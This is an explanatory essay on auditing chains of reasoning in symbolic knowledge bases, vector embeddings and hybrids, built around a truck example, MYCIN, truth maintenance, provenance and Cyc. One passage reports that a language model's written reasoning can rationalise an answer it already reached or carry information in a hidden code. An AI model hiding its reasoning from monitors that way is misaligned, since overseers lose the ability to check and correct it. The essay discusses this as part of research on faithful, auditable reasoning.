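# Auditing multi-step reasoning in symbolic knowledge bases, distributed vectors and hybrids of the two

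## Knowledge bases, vectors and what it takes to audit a chain of reasoning

A knowledge base is a store of explicit facts and if-then rules, which a program uses to derive further facts. Researchers have tried since the 1970s to build large ones, often by writing down common sense by hand. Most AI systems today hold what they have learned as long lists of numbers called vectors, in which no single number stands for any one fact. The difference matters when somebody wants to check a conclusion that rests on several facts, because they can go through those facts one by one in a knowledge base but usually not in vectors. However, vectors look more like what neuroscientists find when they study how the brain holds concepts.

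In *Using a Distributional Semantic Vector Space with a Knowledge Base for Reasoning*, Summers-Stay, Voss and Cassidy (2016) of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory judged vectors the better model of human memory, but they kept a knowledge base in their system because it kept track of the steps. Whether that trade-off was real, and whether it still holds, depends on what the record of steps has to achieve.

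### Facts, rules and the inference engine

A fact in a knowledge base names a relation and the things it relates. Summers-Stay and colleagues write the fact that Paris is the capital of France as (capitalCity Paris France). Many databases use the same three-part pattern of subject, predicate and object, known as a triple.

Rules define what follows from the facts. A Horn rule has any number of conditions, joined by "and", and exactly one conclusion. For example, if X is the father of Z, and Z is the mother of Y, then X is a grandfather of Y (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, *Neurosymbolic AI*, 2020). The letters are variables, so the rule applies to every family in the knowledge base.

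A program called the inference engine applies the rules. It finds facts that match a rule's conditions, replaces the rule's variables with names from those facts, and adds the conclusion to the store. Logicians call this step modus ponens, which means concluding B from A and "if A then B". An engine can work forward from the facts it has or backward from a question. To work backward, it looks for a rule whose conclusion would answer the question, then for facts that meet the rule's conditions.

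Here is a small knowledge base with one fact and three rules:

```
Fact 1   truck 43 is a wrecker truck
Rule 1   if X is a wrecker truck, X is a road vehicle
         with an internal combustion engine
Rule 2   if X is a road vehicle with an internal
         combustion engine, X has pistons
Rule 3   if X has pistons, X needs oil
```

Applying Rule 1 to Fact 1 shows that truck 43 is a road vehicle with an internal combustion engine. Rule 2 then implies that it has pistons, and Rule 3 that it needs oil. The middle of this chain comes from Cyc, a very large hand-built knowledge base, in which Summers-Stay and colleagues found that wrecker trucks inherit the property of having pistons from the wider class of vehicle. The numbered truck and the oil were added to make the chain longer.

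Horn rules give up some expressiveness for speed. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, point out that an engine runs much too slowly if its logic can express everything English can, which is why most symbolic systems use a faster, less expressive logic. The limitation shows even in the truck example, where the three rules make no allowance for a wrecker truck whose engine a mechanic took out last week.

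### Words as points in a space

An embedding is a vector that stands for a word, an entity or a fact, placed so that similar items lie close together. The 2016 system used word2vec, a program that learns word embeddings from ordinary text by giving similar vectors to words that appear in similar sentences. Its vectors were learned from more than 100 billion words of Google News and covered about a million words and short phrases. Each vector has 300 numbers, none of them chosen by a person.

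The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum of products is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

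The nearest neighbours of "backhoe" in the word2vec space include "excavator", "bulldozer" and "dump truck", though no one entered a fact linking them. Differences between vectors also carry information. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result very close to "queen". A knowledge base has no built-in equivalent. Its symbols either match or they don't, so a question about a "tow truck" returns nothing if the store has only "wrecker truck" and nobody has recorded that the two are the same.

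But nearness between vectors is a poor substitute for a premise, because it doesn't show how two things are related. If the vector for "truck" is close to the vector for "oil", an auditor can't tell from that whether trucks need oil, carry it or leak it.

### Localist and distributed representations

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb propose framing the debate over symbols and neural networks in terms of localist and distributed representations, because they think it turns vague when it is about neurons and symbols. A localist representation gives each concept its own identifier or unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations* (1986), defined a distributed representation as one in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts.

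Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* that a reader cannot interpret one component of a distributed vector without knowing the others. They also show that a distributed scheme can represent more objects than a localist one. If a system has D units and uses M of them for each object, a localist scheme can represent D/M objects, whereas a distributed scheme can represent as many objects as there are ways to choose M units from D. With 100 units and five per object, the localist scheme can represent 20 objects and the distributed scheme roughly 75 million.

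The reframing matters in practice because a neural network can also be localist, either fully or to a degree. Diederich (2025), in *AILA*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with an adjustable parameter that ranges from fully localist to fully distributed, and reported the best balance of interpretability and performance at an intermediate setting. The network had two layers, so the experiment shows that such a parameter can work but provides little evidence about large models. *Localist LLMs* (2025), which presents the underlying framework, gives safety auditing as a reason for making locality adjustable.

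Knowing what a unit stands for is not enough to audit the reasoning. If the unit for "pistons" switches on, an auditor learns that pistons came into the computation somewhere, but not what made the unit switch on or what followed from it.

### Five tests

To audit a chain of reasoning is to check it step by step, find which premise a conclusion rests on, and locate the faulty step when the conclusion is wrong. Five tests make this definite enough to apply to any system:

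1. The reasoning divides into steps.
2. A checker can judge each step alone.
3. The record is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that actually produced the answer.
4. Each conclusion leads back to its premises.
5. Whoever finds a fault can repair it without disturbing the rest.

The truck example divides into steps, one for each use of a rule. Many language models also write out what look like steps, in a "chain of thought", before they answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested how far these apparent steps can be trusted. They cut a model's written reasoning off at each step, let the model finish from there 50 times, and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. In one geometry problem, two passages of self-checking read almost alike, but the first did not change the chance of reaching that answer, while the second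 raised it from about 52% to about 94%. When asked to pick out the important steps from the text, language models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. The study used small models working on mathematics, but its results suggest that paragraph breaks are not a reliable guide to the steps of a model's computation.

A step that applies a Horn rule is easy to check on its own. For example, a step that applies Rule 3 to "truck 43 has pistons" can be checked without looking at anything else in the store. Checking a step written in ordinary prose takes judgement. In *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), trained annotators marked whether each step of a model's reasoning was supported by the source passages or followed from them. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.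 The second test can therefore be applied to prose, but it takes a lot of human labour.

Pham and colleagues separate this from the third test, because a step can contradict the documents and still accurately reflect what went on in the model, or agree with them without doing so. Faithfulness is the hardest of the five to establish because it can't be judged by reading the record. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Their warning that designers' claims of inherent interpretability must also be verified applies to knowledge bases too.

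*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes three ways a language model's written reasoning can differ from its computation: the model may justify an answer it has already reached, the text may help the model compute without showing how it does so, or the text may carry information in a hidden code. No leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, which measure how well the written reasoning reflects the computation.

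For the fourth test, Lenat and Marcus suggest that an auditor keep asking "why is that?" The answers should end in facts that somebody supplied, each with a known source. For example, Truck 43 needs oil because it has pistons, it has pistons because of its type of engine, and it has that engine because it is a wrecker truck, which a clerk recorded. How far back an auditor can trace the reasoning depends on how detailed the record is. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for language models that act through tools, finds that a log of a whole run supports only coarse audits, and that tracing a factual claim to its evidence requires a record at the level of individual claims. None of the published descriptions it reviewed reported protection against tampering, so an auditor using such a log has to trust whoever keeps it.

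If truck 43 turns out to be an electric flatbed, someone can repair the knowledge base by deleting Fact 1. The conclusions about the truck's engine, pistons and oil then lose their support, while conclusions about other trucks stay the same. Changing a rule has wider effects, but an auditor can work out which conclusions used it.

Hinton and colleagues used an example about apes to explain why distributed representations behave quite differently. Teaching a network that chimpanzees like onions slightly changes many connection strengths. Gorillas have a similar pattern over the same units, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions also rises, although no one taught it anything about gorillas. In a localist network, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections leaves the gorilla unit's connections unchanged. Hinton and colleagues counted this spread as a virtue, and it does help learning,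 but it makes repair hazardous because correcting one item also changes similar ones. This looks like the deepest conflict between auditing and distributed representation. Better record-keeping might satisfy the other four tests, but the fifth requires that corrections not spread, and the spread is one reason people value these representations.

### Accuracy, plausibility and ease of reading

None of the tests checks whether the conclusion is true. If the clerk typed the wrong number, the knowledge base derives a false conclusion about truck 43, but the derivation is still fully auditable, and auditing it is how someone would find the typing error. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the U.S. standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction between the accuracy of a decision and the accuracy of its explanation.

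Language models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 pieces of written reasoning from three small models and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. In the test set of Pham and colleagues, 49.5% of the reasoning chains with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. They built the set from cases on which automated judges had disagreed, so this figure does not estimate the everyday rate.

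Training a model only on final answers does not inevitably produce flawed steps. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports an audit of a model that was rewarded only for correct final answers. Of its correct attempts, 96.5% explicitly derived the answer, and in 89.4% the earlier statements entailed it. Some of the remainder may have been sound arguments that skipped a line. The rate of flawed steps seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. However, even a flawless written proof may not describe how the model reached its answer.

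A convincing explanation produced afterwards is weaker still. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in its input as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system worked. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation for it.

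An auditable record is also not necessarily readable. Phillips and colleagues note that a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to most of its audience, and that a brief, clear one may leave out much of the process. A program could verify that a million-line derivation passes all five tests, but no person would ever read it through. Familiarity with a system can also mislead people. Hinton and colleagues observed that people who wire up a network by hand find it easy to believe they understand it, but that this understanding is often illusory when the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

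### The claim of 2016

Summers-Stay and colleagues made two claims that are easy to confuse, one about neural plausibility and one about engineering. Neural plausibility is the degree to which a model's representations and operations match what is known of the brain. On evidence from memory, brain imaging and the brain's slow but massively parallel operation, they concluded that whatever the brain uses is much more like a vector space than a knowledge base. Their engineering claim was that the knowledge base, though neither biologically inspired nor plausible, was "convenient" for applying several Horn rules and keeping track of the steps, while vectors were "not yet convenient" for this.

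The claims are independent, since vectors could turn out to be a bad model of the brain and remain hard to audit, or a good model and become easy to audit. The second claim covers only dividing the reasoning into steps and tracing a conclusion back through them, not whether the record is faithful or whether repairs stay local. The words "not yet" also limit the claim to the time of writing. Summers-Stay and colleagues thought their combination of knowledge bases and vectors was probably a stage on the way to a system that would carry out every deductive operation on the vectors themselves. Summers-Stay published an attempt at such a system the following year, in *Deductive and Analogical Reasoning on a Semantically Embedded Knowledge Graph* (2017).

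## How a knowledge base records each step

Before an inference engine can apply a rule, it has to work out which rule to use, which facts meet the rule's conditions, and what each variable stands for. An auditor needs the same information to check the step afterwards, so the engine can produce a record without extra reasoning by saving what it would otherwise discard. Summers-Stay and colleagues kept a knowledge base in 2016 for this convenience.

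### The truck example, backward and forward

Suppose someone asks whether truck 43 needs oil. Backward chaining starts from the question:

1. The goal is "truck 43 needs oil". Rule 3 has a conclusion of this form if X is truck 43, so its condition, "truck 43 has pistons", becomes the new goal.
2. Rule 2 would establish that, if truck 43 is a road vehicle with an internal combustion engine.
3. Rule 1 would establish that, if truck 43 is a wrecker truck.
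4. Fact 1 matches this last goal. No goals remain, so the answer is yes.

Forward chaining starts from Fact 1, with no question in view, and applies Rules 1, 2 and 3 in turn, adding each conclusion to the store. Either way, the proof trace is the same:

| Step | Statement | Rule used | Value of X | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truck 43 is a wrecker truck | none (Fact 1) | – | – |
| 2 | Truck 43 is a road vehicle with an internal combustion engine | Rule 1 | truck 43 | step 1 |
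| 3 | Truck 43 has pistons | Rule 2 | truck 43 | step 2 |
| 4 | Truck 43 needs oil | Rule 3 | truck 43 | step 3 |

Forward chaining can waste effort by deriving conclusions nobody asked for. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, so Cyc generally reasons only when given a question. Backward chaining can still waste effort on rules that don't help answer the question. If the store also had a rule that squeaking hinges need oil, the engine might look for a squeaking hinge on truck 43. The trace above leaves out such failed searches.

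This trace is a simple list because each rule has one condition. When a rule has several conditions, its conclusion rests on several statements, so the proof becomes a tree with the conclusion at the root and stored facts at the leaves. If two branches use the same statement, the engine can store it once and point to it twice. The proof is then a directed acyclic graph, in which branches may rejoin but never form a loop.

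*Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2026) defines such proof graphs exactly for Datalog, a database language built on Horn rules. Suppose a statement v in the graph has arrows to the statements u₁, …, uₙ. The step is valid if the program contains a rule

R₀(x₀) :- R₁(x₁), …, Rₙ(xₙ)

which means that R₀ holds if R₁ to Rₙ all hold, and if some assignment h of values to the variables gives

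v = R₀(h(x₀)) and uᵢ = Rᵢ(h(xᵢ)) for every i.

For step 4 of the truck's trace, h assigns "truck 43" to X. Replacing X with "truck 43" in Rule 3 gives exactly the statements in steps 3 and 4, so step 4 is valid.

A derived fact's identifier can also be a compact record of its derivation. *No Snake Oil* (2026), which applies Datalog to verifying builds of Python packages, uses identifiers of this kind. The identifier R1[R2[F1,F2],F3] means that rule R2 derived a result from facts F1 and F2, and that rule R1 then derived the new fact from that result and F3. The fact that truck 43 needs oil would have the identifier R3[R2[R1[F1]]].

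A large knowledge base may hold millions of derived facts, and recording how each was derived takes up space. *Provenance Guided Rollback Suggestions* (2025) describes an engine that uses less space by storing little more than one number with each fact, the height of its shortest proof tree. When someone asks for an explanation, the system uses these numbers to rebuild a proof one level at a time.

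### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections and let them explore its proof tree while it was still building the tree. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN chained backward from goals such as identifying an organism, prompting the doctor when it needed a fact. As it went, it built a "history tree" with one node for each goal. A node showed the questions put to the doctor or the rules tried, whether each rule had succeeded, and why any had failed. If a rule's condition raised a new goal, MYCIN added a node for that goal beneath the current one.

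The WHY command moved up this tree, and HOW moved down it. In a sample consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN displays its current goal, which is to determine the organism's category. It then lists what it has already established about the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen, and prints Rule 37. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up another level and shows that the category is used to identify the organism, through Rule 3.

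The doctor then uses HOW to query the facts that MYCIN lists as established. For the organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN cites Rule 27. For the gram-negative stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question. The doctor's answer to that question is a leaf of the tree, so there is nothing below it to inspect.

MYCIN's programmers built its rules from a library of 60 basic components, each with an English template. The program could therefore translate the rule it was running into English, so the doctor did not have to rely on a separate description of the rule. The tree held no medical reason for believing Rule 37, however. MYCIN's explanations of how the rule interpreter chose and tried rules did rely on a separate description, which the programmers wrote into the explanation routines. These routines did not read the interpreter's code, so if someone had changed the interpreter without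 updating them, MYCIN could have printed every rule correctly and still given a wrong account of why it was using one.

MYCIN could also use its record of failed rules to explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. It could look up the rules that would have led to that conclusion and report what had blocked them. The four-step trace for truck 43 could not be used this way, because it contains only the steps that worked.

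### Withdrawing a premise

A trace soon goes out of date if people keep correcting the facts. In *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) proposed using the trace to keep the beliefs up to date. A truth maintenance system stores each belief with its justifications, the other beliefs it is based on. When one belief changes, the system recomputes the status of every belief that depends on it.

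In Doyle's scheme, as de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, summarises it, every belief is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). A simple justification has two lists. It is valid when everything on its inlist is in and everything on its outlist is out. The outlist makes room for exceptions, such as the wrecker truck whose engine a mechanic took out last week:

```
Belief    truck 43 has pistons
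Inlist    truck 43 is a road vehicle with an
          internal combustion engine
Outlist   truck 43's engine is in the workshop
```

If a mechanic reports that the engine is in the workshop, the justification for "truck 43 has pistons" stops being valid. The system retracts that belief, along with "truck 43 needs oil", which depends on it. When the engine is back in the truck, the system can restore both beliefs without deriving them again, because it still stores their justifications.

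Now suppose that a service record also states directly that truck 43 needs oil. This belief then has two justifications. If somebody withdraws Fact 1, the beliefs about the engine and pistons go out, but the belief that the truck needs oil stays in because the service record still supports it. A program that deleted everything derived from Fact 1 would wrongly delete that belief too.

A system can also delete too little. Suppose there is no service record, but the store has an extra rule that anything that needs oil has pistons. After Fact 1 is withdrawn, "has pistons" and "needs oil" could continue to justify each other with no other support. In *Truth Maintenance*, a survey of these systems, McAllester (1990) states the requirement that prevents this: if Q appears in the tree of justifications for P, then P must not appear in the tree for Q.

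The same records help locate faults. de Kleer describes a program for troubleshooting electronic circuits. It assumes that every component works and predicts how the circuit should behave. If the measurements contradict the predictions, the program uses the records to find which assumptions were involved. At least one of the components covered by those assumptions must be faulty. The program can't determine which one from the contradiction alone, but it can suggest the most informative measurement to make next.

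de Kleer objected that systems like Doyle's hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so it is hard to compare two rival accounts of the same situation. His assumption-based version gives each belief a label, which lists every minimal set of assumptions that is enough to derive it. Let A be the assumption that the clerk's entry for truck 43 is right, and B the assumption that the service record is right. If nobody doubts the rules, the labels are:

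```
truck 43 has pistons    {A}
truck 43 needs oil      {A}, {B}
```

An auditor can check which beliefs would remain without A by reading their labels, and doesn't have to delete anything. A belief holds if at least one of the sets in its label contains only assumptions the auditor still accepts. If the auditor accepts only B, the belief that oil is needed still holds, but the belief about the pistons does not.

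Suppose a second clerk recorded truck 43 as an electric flatbed, and call that assumption C. A and C can't both be right, so the system marks {A, C} as a "nogood" and removes from the labels any set that contains both. It can still work out what follows from each one separately, which helps an auditor who doesn't yet know which clerk made the mistake.

These labels can become very large. A conclusion with 20 conditions, each of which could rest on either of two separate assumptions, has 2²⁰ minimal sets, or just over a million. McAllester compares this with a simpler method that works out the consequences of one set of premises at a time. That method answers each question in time at most proportional to the total size of the rules, while computing and storing the labels can take exponential time and space even for Horn rules. But if the labels stay small, using them is often faster because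 the system has already worked out the answers.

### The algebra of provenance

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, express the same kind of bookkeeping in school algebra. They give each stored fact its own letter, multiply the letters of facts used together, and add the results for alternative derivations. The provenance of a conclusion c is therefore

P(c) = Σ (over derivation trees t of c) Π (over leaves f of t) f

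To apply this to the truck, it helps to store what is known about classes of vehicle as facts, and to use a single rule to combine them:

```
f1   truck 43 is a wrecker truck
f2   wrecker trucks are road vehicles with an
     internal combustion engine
f3   road vehicles with an internal combustion
     engine have pistons
f4   truck 43 needs oil (from the service record)
r    if X is a C, every C is a D, and every D
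     has pistons, then X needs oil
```

Green and colleagues put letters only on stored facts. Giving the rule a letter as well is a small extension that lets an auditor ask what depends on the rule. The first derivation uses three facts and the rule, and the second uses only the service record, so

P(truck 43 needs oil) = f1·f2·f3·r + f4

To delete a fact, replace its letter with 0. If the fleet buys some electric wrecker trucks, f2 is no longer true, and

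P = f1·0·f3·r + f4 = f4

The conclusion still holds, but only the service record now supports it. Deleting f4 as well would leave 0, meaning no derivation remains. Replacing every letter with 1 gives the number of derivations, which is two.

A semiring is a set of values with addition and multiplication that obey the usual laws but need not allow subtraction. The whole numbers form one, and so do the values true and false, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication. Green and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of database queries, putting such values into the finished polynomial gives the same result as rerunning the query with those values. An auditor can therefore ask many "what if" questions without rerunning the query.

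The polynomial also contains more information than a list of facts. In an example from the paper, with the letters changed, two answers to a query have provenance 2a² + ab and 2b² + ab. Both use the same two facts, a and b, so a list would not distinguish them. But if the auditor stops trusting fact a and sets it to 0, the first answer disappears and the second still has two of its three derivations. de Kleer's labels would also show this difference, because they record alternative sets of facts separately, but they would not show the number of derivations or how often each uses a fact.

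Green and colleagues developed the method for ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between independent databases. Its users needed to set conditions on which data to trust, and to trace the effects when somebody deleted a fact. Tannen put the overhead of provenance in ORCHESTRA at about 30% in a 2017 talk, reproduced in Gatterbauer's lecture slides for *Principles of scalable data management*. That seems a modest overhead for supporting both tasks.

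Recursive rules make this harder, because a conclusion that can help derive itself may have infinitely many derivation trees. Green and colleagues handle these cases with infinite series instead of polynomials. *PAGR* (2026), a proposed framework for grounding language models in retrieved facts, suggests that a practical system could keep only derivations up to a fixed depth. This keeps the record finite, but an auditor who deletes a fact may wrongly think that a conclusion has lost its last support when a longer derivation still exists.

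### Checking a proof without trusting its source

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. To check the trace for truck 43, a program looks up Fact 1, puts "truck 43" into three rules, and compares the results with the statements in the table. It doesn't have to search for anything. More generally, *PAGR* shows that if the number of conditions per rule is fixed, checking a derivation takes time proportional to its size, plus the time needed to look up the facts at the leaves.

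An auditor can rely on a small program that checks a proof and ignore the large one that found it. Logicians call this the de Bruijn criterion. *Generative Logic* (2025) states that a system satisfies it if a small program can check the system's proofs independently. The paper's engine exports its proofs to Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and also checks them with a second verifier that shares no code with the prover.

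Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, has about 5,000 lines of code, according to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026). It only decides whether a given proof establishes a given statement. The paper treats all proof-finding tools, including Lean's own, as untrusted because the kernel should catch their errors. For the same reason, people can accept a proof written by a language model without trusting the model.

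*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports a project in which no human reviewed any proof. People still had to trust Lean's kernel and the formal statement, since a checker can't tell whether a statement captures what somebody meant. In the hardware design, the kernel checked only the link from the specification to the first design files. Other tools had to check the links from there to the circuit, because no general translator existed from Verilog, the hardware language, into Lean.

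A proof can pass such a check without faithfully recording how the program reached its answer. *Generative Logic* describes cutting the prover's history down to the steps each proof needs and putting them in a readable order. This is sensible for readers, but the result no longer describes everything the prover did. More generally, a program could find an answer by any means and build a valid proof afterwards, and the checker would accept it.

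### The case from Cyc

Lenat and Marcus argue for explicit reasoning as a basis for trustworthy AI. Their main evidence is Cyc, which Lenat led for decades. A team spent about 2,000 person-years writing tens of millions of assertions by hand for its knowledge base. They state that Cyc produces "a complete, auditable, step-by-step trace" of every argument, including the provenance of each fact and rule.

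In one example, the engine must determine whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. A daughter is one's child and people love their children, so this person loves this daughter. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy. Happy people smile, which contradicts the assumption, so the engine concludes that the person is smiling. The same chain of steps explains why.

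The axioms in this example hold only by default, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument, not a proof. They warn that a long chain can go wrong if each step is only usually true, and Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each of a hundred steps held 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 37% of the time, even if the trace recorded every step correctly.

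Cyc also gathers arguments on both sides of a question. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, and most people in Vitoria mainly speak Basque at home, Cyc has one argument that he speaks Spanish at home and another that he speaks Basque. Cyc ranks the second argument higher because it is more specific. An auditor would have to check that ranking as well as the steps of both arguments.

Cyc gets its speed from more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each suited to a particular type of problem. One handles relations such as physical location. Following the links from Austin to the Milky Way could take dozens of steps, so this reasoner stores all the consequences of such links ahead of time and looks up the answer in one step. Lenat and Marcus don't explain whether the trace then shows the lookup or the chain of links behind it. Cyc's general theorem prover, which could in principle handle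 any problem, timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and Lenat writes in a footnote that the team switched it off about a decade earlier.

Lenat and Marcus give figures for Cyc's size and the work that went into it, but they report no experiment on its traces. They don't measure how often a trace is complete, or whether people can use one to find a planted error. The closest they come is a project with the Cleveland Clinic, in which Cyc looked for causal chains that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. One chain ran from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. It also implied that the patient should have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check against patient records. This example illustrates how an explicit chain can be useful, but they don't report how many such chains held up.

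*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc as a closed, proprietary system that has had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, the company that develops it. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to check whether its traces are complete, and the evidence that they are comes largely from its builders. Datalog engines and proof checkers support the case for recording steps independently of Cyc, but they handle much narrower kinds of knowledge.

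### How the knowledge base does on the five tests

A store of plain Horn rules can pass all five tests if the engine writes the record as it applies the rules and truth maintenance limits the effects of a repair to whatever depended on the faulty item.

Working systems usually need more than plain Horn rules, and this makes some of the tests harder to pass. The clearest case is a rule with exceptions. If a step concludes that truck 43 has pistons because nobody has reported its engine in the workshop, a checker needs more than the step itself, because it has to search the store for such a report. The identifiers in *No Snake Oil* omit negated conditions because no particular fact corresponds to them. They also omit tests that the reasoning engine computes as it runs, such as whether a name matches a pattern, so users have to go back to the rule to see those tests. Specialised reasoners cause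 a different problem, because a single "step" may be the solution of a system of equations.

The record's faithfulness depends heavily on how engineers build it. A proof that the system reconstructs on demand, as in *Provenance Guided Rollback Suggestions*, is a valid derivation, but when several derivations exist, it may not be the one the engine originally used. This hardly matters for many audits, since either proof justifies the conclusion. It matters more when an auditor wants to know why a program behaved as it did, or suspects a bug in the engine.

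Facts are easier to repair than rules. In the standard interface that McAllester describes, users can change the premises as often as they like, but they can never remove a rule once they have added it. An engineer who expects to find faulty rules can make each rule depend on its own assumption, which plays much the same role as the letter r in the truck's polynomial. Withdrawing that assumption withdraws the rule, along with every conclusion that has no other support.

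## Where a complete record still falls short of an explanation

An engineer can withdraw a faulty rule only after somebody notices the fault, and a proof trace gives little help with that. It shows that a program applied a rule correctly, but not why anyone should believe the rule. The missing justifications became a problem for MYCIN's developers when they tried to use its rules to teach medical students.

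### Rules without reasons

One of MYCIN's simplest rules was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, wrote an essay that year on why this rule was so hard to understand. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

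MYCIN couldn't have helped, because it held only the rule. The missing steps appear in an edited version of a 1983 article by Clancey, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*:

```
a young child takes tetracycline
  → the drug builds up in the growing bones
  → the permanent teeth turn dark
  → this is an undesirable change to the body
  → so don't give the drug
```

These steps matter in unusual cases. If an infection is likely to kill the child, a doctor who knows that the rule protects teeth can decide to break it. A program that has only the rule has no basis for that exception, and an auditor who reads its trace will find every step valid.

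Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not using them in practice, so the missing reasons weren't simply an oversight. It is also unclear how much to write down, since each step in an explanation has its own explanation, and for tetracycline these soon involve the theory of chemical bonds. People are usually satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, such as not wanting black teeth, but a satisfying explanation can be false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it still works as a memory aid.

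Some conditions in MYCIN's rules were not medical reasons for their conclusions. One rule links alcoholism to certain organisms in bacterial meningitis, but only if the patient is over 17. The age condition stops MYCIN from asking about alcoholism in children, because the rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics. A trace records this condition in the same way as the medical ones, so an auditor could easily mistake it for a finding about age and meningitis.

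Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, responded to this kind of problem by having a system derive its own rules and keep the derivation. He had worked with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program couldn't answer, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The programmers had used that fact when they wrote the code, but didn't need to include it for the code to work.

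Swartout's system, XPLAIN, contains an automatic programmer that writes the advice program from two sources. One is a model of cause and effect. For example, low potassium makes parts of the heart more likely to interfere with its normal pacing, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm, and too much digitalis has the same effect. The other is a set of general principles, including this one:

```
If   a finding causes a dangerous change, and
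     too much of the drug also causes that change,
then reduce the dose for patients with the finding.
```

XPLAIN searches the model for findings that fit the principle and finds low potassium and high calcium. It writes a check for each and saves the path from the principle to the finished code. When a doctor asked the old program why it was asking for the calcium level, it replied only that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, as a step towards beginning therapy. XPLAIN explains that high calcium has the same effect on the heart as low potassium, so it will reduce the dose.

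This extends the trace, but a doctor who asks why low potassium has this effect still reaches a link that somebody put into the model by hand. Clancey also came to doubt that a rule has one objective justification that could be recorded. Clancey recommended instead keeping a "design rationale" that cites the shortcomings the previous version showed in use. This would at least warn a later engineer that a proposed change might bring back an old problem.

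### What the names contribute

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after abilities they hoped the programs had. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he advised a researcher who had called a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. He was just as suspicious of "is a", the relation that assigns things to classes. Paine notes that McDermott spent three pages on its misuse, in a 2009 summary that shares the title of McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*.

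The truck example depends on "is a" and on several other helpful names. Here it is with codes in their place:

```
Fact 1   G43 is a P1
Rule 1   if X is a P1, X is a P2
Rule 2   if X is a P2, X is a P3
Rule 3   if X is a P3, X is a P4
```

The engine derives "G43 is a P4" in the same steps as before, and a checker accepts the proof, but a reader learns nothing about trucks or oil from it. The codes could also stand for "poodle", "dog", "animal with lungs" and "thing that needs oxygen", and every step would still be valid.

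What a proof is about depends on how people use its symbols, not on the proof's form. For example, a clerk enters "wrecker truck" after looking at a truck, and a mechanic who reads "needs oil" fetches some. In hybrid systems, a neural network may assign the symbols instead, and it can learn the wrong meaning for a symbol without making any proof invalid.

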